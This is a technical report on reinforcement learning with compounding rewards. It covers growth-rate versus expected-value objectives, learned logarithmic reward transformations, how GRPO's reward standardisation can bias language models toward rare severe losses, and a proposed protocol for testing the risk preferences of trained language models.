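To choose the logarithm, a designer must first recognise that outcomes compound. Baumann and colleagues therefore developed a procedure that estimates a suitable transformation from the agent's experience. It uses a variance-stabilising transformation, which rescales a quantity so that its fluctuations have the same size at every level.

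The procedure starts by recording one run of the game, at full stake in the case of the coin toss. For each step it plots the current return R against the logarithm of the squared change in R, then fits a smooth curve through the points. The curve estimates v(R), the typical squared change at each level of return. The transformation is

h(R) = ∫ du / √v(u), integrated up to R

and the agent then trains on the increments of h(R) instead of the increments of R.

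On the coin toss, a player with wealth R gains 0.5R or loses 0.4R. The squared changes are 0.25R² and 0.16R², so √v(R) is about 0.45R. The integral of 1/(0.45u) is about 2.2 ln R, which is the logarithm up to a constant factor. Under additive dynamics, with gains of 50 and losses of 40, the squared changes don't depend on R, so the integral is linear in R and the rewards keep their original proportions. The procedure therefore gives the right transformation in both cases without requiring information about how outcomes accumulate.

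PPO agents trained on the learned transformation had a higher median than those trained on the exact logarithm, but this comparison uses only one trained policy of each kind. In theory, the same stake is optimal under both rewards, so the difference more likely reflects how well each training run went, or a fitted curve that wasn't exactly logarithmic.

The method also requires more than constant fluctuations. The increments should be independent and follow the same distribution at every step, so that the expected increment equals the long-run average. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate this condition.

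The general version of the algorithm has a more serious problem because it fits a new transformation to every episode. This changes the constant factor in front of the logarithm, which is harmless if it stays fixed, as it did on the coin toss. With a stake of f, the typical change in wealth is about 0.45fR, so the refitted transformation is the logarithm divided by 0.45f. The average transformed gain per toss is then about 0.055 at a stake of 0.25 and 0.09 at a stake of 0.1. It continues to rise as the stake shrinks towards zero, so an agent trained this way on the coin toss would learn to bet almost nothing.

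### Cart-pole and the reacher

Baumann and colleagues tested the general version on two standard simulations, using REINFORCE as the learning algorithm. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In reacher, it moves a jointed arm to a target. They trained each algorithm five times and changed the physics between training and testing.

| | Cart-pole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the test | Pole length from 0.5 to 1 | One link's length from 1 to 1.5 |
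| Training episodes | 1,000, of 100 steps each | 500, of 200 steps each |
| Test episodes | 100, of 200 steps each | 100, of 200 steps each |
| Reported result | Transformed rewards slightly better | Only transformed rewards still worked |

The scores appear only in plots. On cart-pole, the agents with transformed rewards came closer than the ordinary agents to the maximum score of 200. On the reacher, both kinds of agent improved in training, but in the test the ordinary agents scored close to the minimum.

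These results measure robustness to altered physics. We can't tell from them which criterion an agent follows, because an expected-value maximiser and a growth-rate maximiser would both keep the pole up for as long as possible and bring the arm to its target. Cart-pole has an absorbing state, since a fallen pole ends the episode, but with rewards of fixed size an expected-value maximiser already has reason to avoid it.

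It isn't clear why the transformation would help on cart-pole. The agent earns 1 point for every step, so the change in return is always 1 and the learned transformation should be a straight line. One possible explanation is that the algorithm computed the transformation from discounted rewards, which shrink by 1% a step at the discount factor of 0.99. The transformation would then cancel the discount and make the agent more far-sighted.

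The published pseudocode can't settle this. It averages the transformed increments over an episode, so taken literally it would give a five-step cart-pole episode the same score as a 100-step one. It also omits the inverse square root from the integral. The experiments presumably used something different.

Baumann and colleagues also used the transformation to score learning curves while tuning the learning rates and discount factors of other algorithms. Over five runs, this scoring method matched an existing tuning method on the cart-pole task and beat it on the reacher task. Neither task involved a choice between a safe and a risky action.

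### The geometric-mean method

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid fitting a transformation. Their agent maximises a weighted sum of the usual objective and an estimate of the growth rate G:

(1 − λ) · E(discounted return) + λ · G

The weight λ lies between 0, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and 1, which leaves only the growth term. Because the two terms have different units, the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards.

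When outcomes compound, the growth factor over N rounds is the geometric mean of the multipliers, (R_N/R_0)^(1/N). Sheng and Baumann replace this with a quantity they can compute from any rewards, including negative ones. They add up the rewards in a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the total's absolute value, and restore the sign:

Ĝ = sign(S) · |S|^(1/N), where S is the sum of N consecutive rewards

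The estimate then enters a version of Q-learning that updates its values from N rewards at a time.

This is no longer a growth rate, because it does not divide the gain by the agent's starting wealth. If a player with 100 stakes everything on each of two tosses and goes to 150 and then to 90, the rewards are +50 and −60. Their sum is −10, and with N = 2 the estimate is about −3.2. A player who starts with 10,000 and gets the same tosses has an estimate of about −32, even though both players lost wealth at the same rate.

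In short windows, the wrong stake also maximises the estimate's expected value. On the coin toss, the stake that does so over a single window is about 0.32 for N = 2 and 0.18 for N = 5. These stakes are much closer to the Kelly fraction than to a full stake, so the method can produce agents that grow their wealth. With very long windows, the estimate recovers the growth factor when wealth is growing, but approaches −1 when wealth is shrinking, however fast the losses accumulate.

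With additive rewards, taking a root can make an agent less careful about rare, severe losses. In an earlier example, a risky action earned 1 point or lost 1,000, and a safe action earned 0.5. The safe action has the higher long-run average once the loss probability exceeds 0.05%. With N = 5, the safe action has the higher estimate only when that probability exceeds about 0.7%, because the fifth root turns a loss of nearly 1,000 points into about 4.

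Sheng and Baumann tested the method on cart-pole with N = 5, giving 1 point for each balanced step and subtracting 1 when the pole fell. They also tested it on lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with N = 2. They tried a range of values for λ and averaged rewards over 100 test episodes. For most values of λ, the median score was higher than that of ordinary multi-step Q-learning in both simulations, but they plot the scores without giving exact figures.

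They say that only λ varied between the agents, but their lunar-lander agents learned from separate windows of rewards while the baseline used overlapping ones. That difference alone could have changed the scores.

The mean scores rose too. No agent can beat an expected-value maximiser on expected reward, so the baseline must have fallen short of the maximum. The extra term seems to have helped the agents learn, and the experiment doesn't show that they gave up any expected reward for growth. The method's theory also assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent losses.

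In their 2026 overview, Baumann and colleagues report that the method with λ = 1 learned a winning policy on the coin toss. They don't report the learned stakes, so the policy may still be far from the Kelly fraction. They also note that the method works only with discrete actions and that users must tune both λ and N.

### Exponential rewards, variance penalties and tail risk

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, an older field, also changes the objective to make agents more careful. Its most common method applies an exponential function to the return, with a parameter β that is negative for a risk-averse agent and positive for a risk-seeking one. On the coin toss, Baumann and colleagues found that the risk-averse version always learned to stake nothing. The risk-seeking version failed because the exponentials of its enormous returns were too large for the computer to handle.

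According to the paper, the exponential suits returns that grow logarithmically, as when a robot arm moves quickly at first and slows down near its target. Compounding wealth instead grows faster over time.

Staking nothing is close to optimal for this objective. A risk-averse agent with an exponential reward should bet about 0.25/|β| on each toss, regardless of its wealth. With β = −1 and a wealth of 100, that is a stake of 0.25%. With β = −0.01, the agent should stake 25, which equals the Kelly fraction at the start but is only 0.25% of its wealth once that reaches 10,000. PPO may therefore have learned to maximise the reward it was given.

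Penalising variance comes closer to growth maximisation. For small percentage changes, the growth rate is approximately the mean change minus half its variance, and Sheng and Baumann derive the same form for wealth that compounds continuously. An agent that maximised this approximation would stake about 0.247 on the coin toss. The approximation fails for severe losses because variance understates how hard they are to recover from. In the severe-loss gamble, the same agent would be indifferent at a loss probability of about 0.051, roughly midway between p_T and p_E.

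Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the mean, so an agent can apply any criterion to it afterwards. An agent maximises growth if it chooses the action with the highest average logarithm of the possible multipliers. If it instead judges actions by the average of their worst 5% of one-round outcomes, it refuses the risky action in the severe-loss gamble above a loss probability of about 0.4%, which is much more cautious than growth requires. Work on such objectives continues, for example in a 2025 paper on exponential criteria by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, which the overview cites. Baumann and colleagues leave the relation between growth and other risk measures to future research.

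### Is the growth policy optimal?

The overview calls the policy that switches at p_T "optimal" and the one that switches at p_E "suboptimal". Economists have objected to this usage for decades. Paul Samuelson argued in the 1970s that a person with logarithmic utility would choose to maximise growth, but that a long horizon gives nobody else a reason to do so.

Over a long enough run, a policy that maximises growth rate almost certainly ends ahead of any policy with a lower growth rate. Samuelson argued that a player who ends ahead more often isn't necessarily better off, because the size of the wins and losses also matters.

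In the coin toss, for example, an agent with a risk aversion of η = 2 would stake about 0.125, half the Kelly fraction, for any number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the Kelly player is ahead of this agent in about 80% of runs and has a median wealth of 50,000 against 10,600. But in an unlucky run with 474 heads, about the fifth percentile, the Kelly player has 150 and the cautious agent has 579. The PPO agent with the logarithmic reward would have about 520 if it staked 0.10. Someone who cared mostly about bad outcomes would prefer this PPO agent to one that had found the growth-maximising stake.

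Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, sets out the axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy if they maximise the growth of their wealth, so we can ask which axioms someone would reject. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, treats the coin toss as an ordinary case of risk aversion, with the logarithm as the most common of many suitable utility functions.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Ford makes the related point that any finite series of compounding bets is equivalent to a single bet on the final outcome, provided the player doesn't care about the path. A hundred coin tosses at full stake are one lottery with 101 possible results. Someone who maximises expected wealth should play, and someone with logarithmic utility should not. Compounding determines the lottery's payoffs, but not which of the two people is right.

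*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* goes further and argues that a general theory of risky decisions needs psychology. Hulme and colleagues reply that this criticism misunderstands growth-optimal theory, which they say has made successful predictions in experiments where it differs from expected utility. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) answer that the reply misread them and did not refute their criticism.

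The experimental evidence helps describe how people choose, but it can't establish what an agent should maximise. The critics are right that even if everyone adjusted their choices to maximise growth, a designer could still want an agent that was more cautious, or one that took more risk. The growth rate is a good default for a single agent that bears the results of its choices over a long time, but it can be called optimal only relative to a stated preference.

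The logarithm is sometimes the wrong reward. For example, a designer who values every life equally would not want an agent to learn from the logarithm of lives saved. A comment on *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a post on the same forum, notes that risk aversion about lives implies that each further life saved is worth less as the total grows.

### When many copies make expected value sensible

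Expected value is the right goal for someone who owns many copies of an agent, each facing independent risks, and cares only about the copies' total wealth. Whether the copies share their winnings along the way matters a great deal.

If the copies don't share wealth until the end, an owner of 1,000 copies will probably get far less than the expected total after 100 tosses at full stake, because that total depends so heavily on rare runs. For 1,000 tosses, the owner would need more than 10^40 copies to get close to the expected total.

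A few copies are enough if they pool their wealth after every toss and divide it equally. Each copy bets on its own coin, so the pool's multiplier is the average of the copies' multipliers.

| Copies | Stake that maximises the pool's growth | Growth rate of the pool at full stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.053 |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.029 |

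With five copies, staking everything is the best choice under both criteria. The two criteria also give the same answer for a fleet of delivery robots whose owner replaces each destroyed robot. The loss is no longer permanent for the owner, so the direct route is the better choice if replacements are cheap enough.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Robson, Samuelson and Steiner distinguish idiosyncratic risk, which strikes individuals separately, from aggregate risk, which strikes everyone together. They show that the growth-optimal portfolio problem corresponds to growth under aggregate risk. If all the copies bet on the same coin, pooling changes nothing, and the stake that maximises growth is still a quarter. Copies of one trained policy are especially exposed to aggregate risk because they make the same mistakes in the same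 situations.

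## Applying the test to language models trained by reinforcement learning

Language models often run in many copies, and many are trained partly by reinforcement learning, but there appears to be no published study that trains one this way on risky choices and compares its indifference point with p_E and p_T. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the training method and of how finished models choose between gambles.

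### How group-relative training scores an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. A whole answer usually receives a single reward, such as 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular policy-gradient method for such models, and it needs no critic. For each prompt the model samples a group of G answers. The score of answer i, called its advantage, is

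A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that subtracting the group mean from each reward only shrinks the average update by a constant factor, so the update still points towards higher expected reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction of the average update.

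### A rare severe loss in a group of eight

The figures in this part are this report's own calculations. The risky action again earns +1 with probability 0.98 and −1,000 otherwise, for a mean of about −19, but the safe action now earns 0. Of eight sampled answers, four choose the risky action and four the safe one, and each risky answer gets its own draw.

| Risky answers that lose | Chance | Score of each winner | Score of each loser | Sum of risky scores | Same sum without the division |
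|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | +1 | – | +4 | +2 |
| 1 | 7.5% | +0.38 | −2.65 | −1.5 | −498.5 |
| 2 | 0.2% | +0.58 | −1.73 | −2.3 | −999 |

The eight scores always add up to zero, so the sum over the risky answers determines which action the update makes more likely. That sum averages about +3.6, so training makes the risky action more likely. If the algorithm subtracts the mean but skips the division, the sum averages about −38, and training makes the safe action more likely.

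No score can be larger in size than √(G − 1), where G is the number of answers in a group (*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, 2026). For eight answers the bound is 2.65, so a loss of a million gets practically the same score as a loss of 1,000. Rewards are divided by about 331 in a group with one loss of 1,000 and by 0.5 in a group without losses, so each unit of reward counts about 660 times as much in the group without losses.

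An expected-reward maximiser would refuse this gamble at any loss probability above 0.1%. With four risky and four safe answers, standardised training favours the gamble at loss probabilities up to about 25%. If only one of the eight answers is risky, the limit rises to 50%, because that answer scores either +2.65 or −2.65 regardless of the size of the win or loss. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes the same effect in groups of two, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The effect weakens slowly as groups grow. At a loss probability of 2%, with half the answers risky, a group would need roughly 240 answers before the average update favoured the safe action.

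Standardising rewards can also make a model appear to maximise growth. Suppose each answer commits the model to one action for a whole episode, and the reward is the final wealth. In a group with exactly one risky answer, training favours the action that more often yields the higher final wealth, so the model behaves like the earlier agents that compared medians. The next table gives the loss probability at which a model trained on such groups would switch to the safe action.

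| Gamble | p_T | p_E | Switch, one-round episodes | Switch, 20-round episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (l = 0.5, w = 2, s = 1.2) | 0.368 | 0.533 | 0.5 | 0.377 |
| Severe loss (l = 0.05, w = 1.1, s = 1.02) | 0.024 | 0.076 | 0.5 | 0.034 |

A model trained on 20-round episodes would switch much nearer to p_T than to p_E in both gambles. If it were trained on single rounds instead, it would take excessive risks in the severe-loss gamble. The exact switch points depend on the mix of answers. With four risky answers out of eight, for example, the one-round switch in the severe-loss gamble falls to about 0.27, still more than three times p_E. Without the division, and with enough groups, the switch should be at p_E in every case.

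### Training without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes both the division by the standard deviation and a correction for answer length. The paper focused on maths problems with fixed answers, where dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

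In Bereket and Leskovec's test, models predicted the probability of yes-or-no outcomes that depended on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. A prediction of 99% scores −0.01 when it is right and −4.6 when it is wrong, so overconfidence amounts to a bet with small gains and large losses.

In a simulation with 20 categories of question, the GRPO model after training predicted the lowest available probability, 1%, wherever the true probability was below one half, and the highest, 99%, wherever it was above. Its predictions missed the observed frequencies by 0.239 on average. Without GRPO's division step, the average error was 0.002, compared with 0.005 for PPO. When Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was then trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

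In these experiments, all the answers in a group face the same observed outcome. Rewards spread out most when the overconfident predictions fail, so dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty. The eight-answer gamble would also be slightly worse if its four risky answers always won or lost together. The average sum would rise from 3.6 to 3.84 and the limit from 25% to 50%. The experiments provide the best published evidence that standardising can make a language model neglect severe losses, although the models were making predictions, not choosing between actions.

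The division does harm only in some settings. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved answers when a learned model supplied noisy rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that group scores have a further bias, which removing the division would not fix because the division rescales it but does not cause it. The DAPO variant discards groups whose answers all earn the same reward (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). These groups contribute nothing to the update anyway, so discarding them would not correct the bias towards the risky action.

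Agents that act over many steps need separate checks, because some implementations standardise scores over steps instead of whole episodes. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a group of four episodes became a pool of up to 200 steps, and individual scores reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, excludes safety violations from the comparison and gives each one a fixed negative score. In the eight-answer gamble, that penalty would have to be dozens of times as large as the score of an ordinary win to outweigh the wins, because there are 49 of them for every loss.

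### How existing models choose

Most studies of language models and risk give an already trained model a gamble in a prompt and record its choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of one-off gambles, either stating the odds or listing 20 or 100 past outcomes. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. The choices of conversational models correlated below 0.5, and changed much more when the models saw outcomes instead of odds.

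Later models appear closer still to expected value. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a play currency), a gamble with an expected value of 10. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at a sure amount of 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. They think newer models simply calculate the expected value. Consistent with this, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models switched between options more sharply at the point of equal expected value when they could reason before answering.

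Models became somewhat cautious again when the stakes were larger. Mikaelson and colleagues raised a gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, with payoffs of half or one and a half times that value. The share of expected value that models would give up for a certain payoff rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent with logarithmic utility and wealth outside the gamble would also become more cautious as the stakes grew, but it would never give up more than about 13%. Sonnet's 24% is close to what an isoelastic risk aversion of 2 would give. All these gambles had even odds and none was repeated, so they provide little evidence about how models treat rare losses or long-run growth.

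Fewer studies let wealth carry over. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), nine model runs staked a play currency on their own predictions over four rounds, and their average holding rose from 1 million to 6.7 million. The true odds were unknown, so the stakes can't be compared with the Kelly fraction. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a game with known odds, in which players stake a proportion of their points on which of two colours of box hides a coin. If the bet pays even money, the Kelly fraction is 0.2 when six boxes in ten share a colour and 0.8 when nine do, while an expected-value maximiser always stakes the maximum. The study scores models by total points and a fitted risk-aversion parameter, but the stakes would be a good test of the two criteria.

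*KellyBench* has the most realistic compounding, with one bankroll carried through a whole football season. All five models lost money on average. Their average losses over five runs ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, but nine runs used no principled way of setting stakes, and in seven runs the model wrote code for the Kelly fraction and never called it. Kimi K2.5 did this and then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. The models predicted results less accurately than the bookmakers, so we can't tell from these losses which criterion they were following.

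### Choices changed by training

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers or target probabilities, can set the model's attitude to risk quite precisely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion. On gambles not used in training, measured risk aversion was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001.

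In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character and trained four models to answer as though the description were in their prompt. The target was constant absolute risk aversion, under which the agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38 however rich it is. This matches neither criterion, because an expected-reward maximiser would value the gamble at $50 and a growth-rate maximiser would become less cautious about it as its wealth grew.

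When the test format changed, the best character-trained Qwen models still made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases, against 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on worked gambles. For the two Gemma models, the gamble-trained versions did as well as the character-trained ones or better. When models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained on gambles often put all of it on the risky option.

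There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues compared open models after each stage of their training and found no systematic effect of the reinforcement-learning stage on risky choices. They suspect that the earlier supervised stage makes reasoning models different. But this training was general-purpose and did not reward models for the outcomes of gambles. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a model on risky-choice problems but rewarded it for predicting what people would choose, and a model can learn to predict cautious choices without becoming cautious itself. The model's written reasoning compared expected values and considered human attitudes to risk.

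### A protocol for language models

The experimenter should start with a model whose weights are available, keep an untouched copy, and train it on gambles in at least three separate runs. Two runs use plain wealth as the reward, one with standard GRPO and one without the division. The third uses logarithmic wealth, to check that the model can learn to switch at p_T at all. The experimenter can test each trained model at every loss probability, so each run gives a whole curve of choices, but each run still needs repeating with several random seeds.

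The test prompts should come in compounding and additive versions with the same first-round odds. With $100 to start, the compounding version of the published gamble offers a choice between a safe gain of 20% and a gamble that doubles or halves the balance. The additive version offers a choice between a safe gain of $20 and a gamble that wins $100 or loses $50. The additive prompt should specify that the balance may fall below zero, so that the control doesn't introduce a permanent loss. The next table gives the predicted switch points, with logarithmic utility applied to one round at a time.

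| Prompt | Expected-value maximiser | Growth-rate maximiser | Fixed logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding, many rounds | 0.533 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Additive, many rounds | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.368 |
| One round only | 0.533 | No prediction | 0.368 |
| Number of rounds unstated | 0.533 | Depends on what the model assumes | 0.368 |

The last two rows matter because *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) argues that the right choice on a single coin flip is indeterminate until someone specifies the wider dynamics. If a model switches at 0.368 when the prompt says there is only one round, long-run growth can't be the reason.

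Half the tests should state the odds, and half should require the model to learn them from feedback. The second half could follow *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), which uses a 120-round task whose instructions give the rewards and the loss but not the chance of an attack. The history must be long enough to include rare losses. If the probability of a loss is 0.03, a history of 20 outcomes has a 54% chance of containing no losses, compared with about 5% for 100 outcomes. Feedback within a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so this half tests how the trained model learns from what it reads. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared such choices with simple strategies, including picking whatever paid best in the last round. Experimenters should make the same comparison, because a model using that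 strategy could look cautious or reckless without following either criterion.

The test gambles should differ from the training gambles in both multipliers and format, given what happened to the gamble-trained Qwen models. The wording should also vary, because Claude Opus 5's indifference point in the 20-token gamble moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether Mikaelson and colleagues listed all the sure amounts together or asked about each separately. Some prompts should forbid explanation, like those in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), because this makes it harder for the model to calculate its answer.

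### Recalled rules and learned criteria

Unlike a small network trained from scratch, a language model starts with information about gambling from its pretraining text, including the Kelly criterion. A prompt that mentions a compounding bankroll may be enough for it to derive the growth-maximising choice. It may equally retrieve the claim that rational agents maximise expected value. Either midpoint can therefore appear without any reinforcement learning on gambles, so the experimenter has to compare the trained model with a copy that has not had this training, using identical prompts.

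| Midpoint before training | Midpoint after training | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.37 | Training moved the model towards growth |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | Recall is enough to explain the result |
| 0.37 | 0.53 | Training moved the model towards expected value |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | Recall is enough to explain the result |

Even a change from one midpoint to the other could come from better arithmetic, since Ge and colleagues found that models trained in mathematical reasoning choose more like expected-value maximisers. The experimenter can measure that effect by training another copy for as long on maths problems without any gambles. The experimenter can also remove the cues for recall by describing the gamble without money, for instance as a bacterial culture that doubles or halves. If the trained model still switches near 0.37 in that version and the untouched copy does not, training is the likelier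 cause. Even then, if the shift appears with standard GRPO but not when the division is removed, the model has learned to prefer the action that wins more often.
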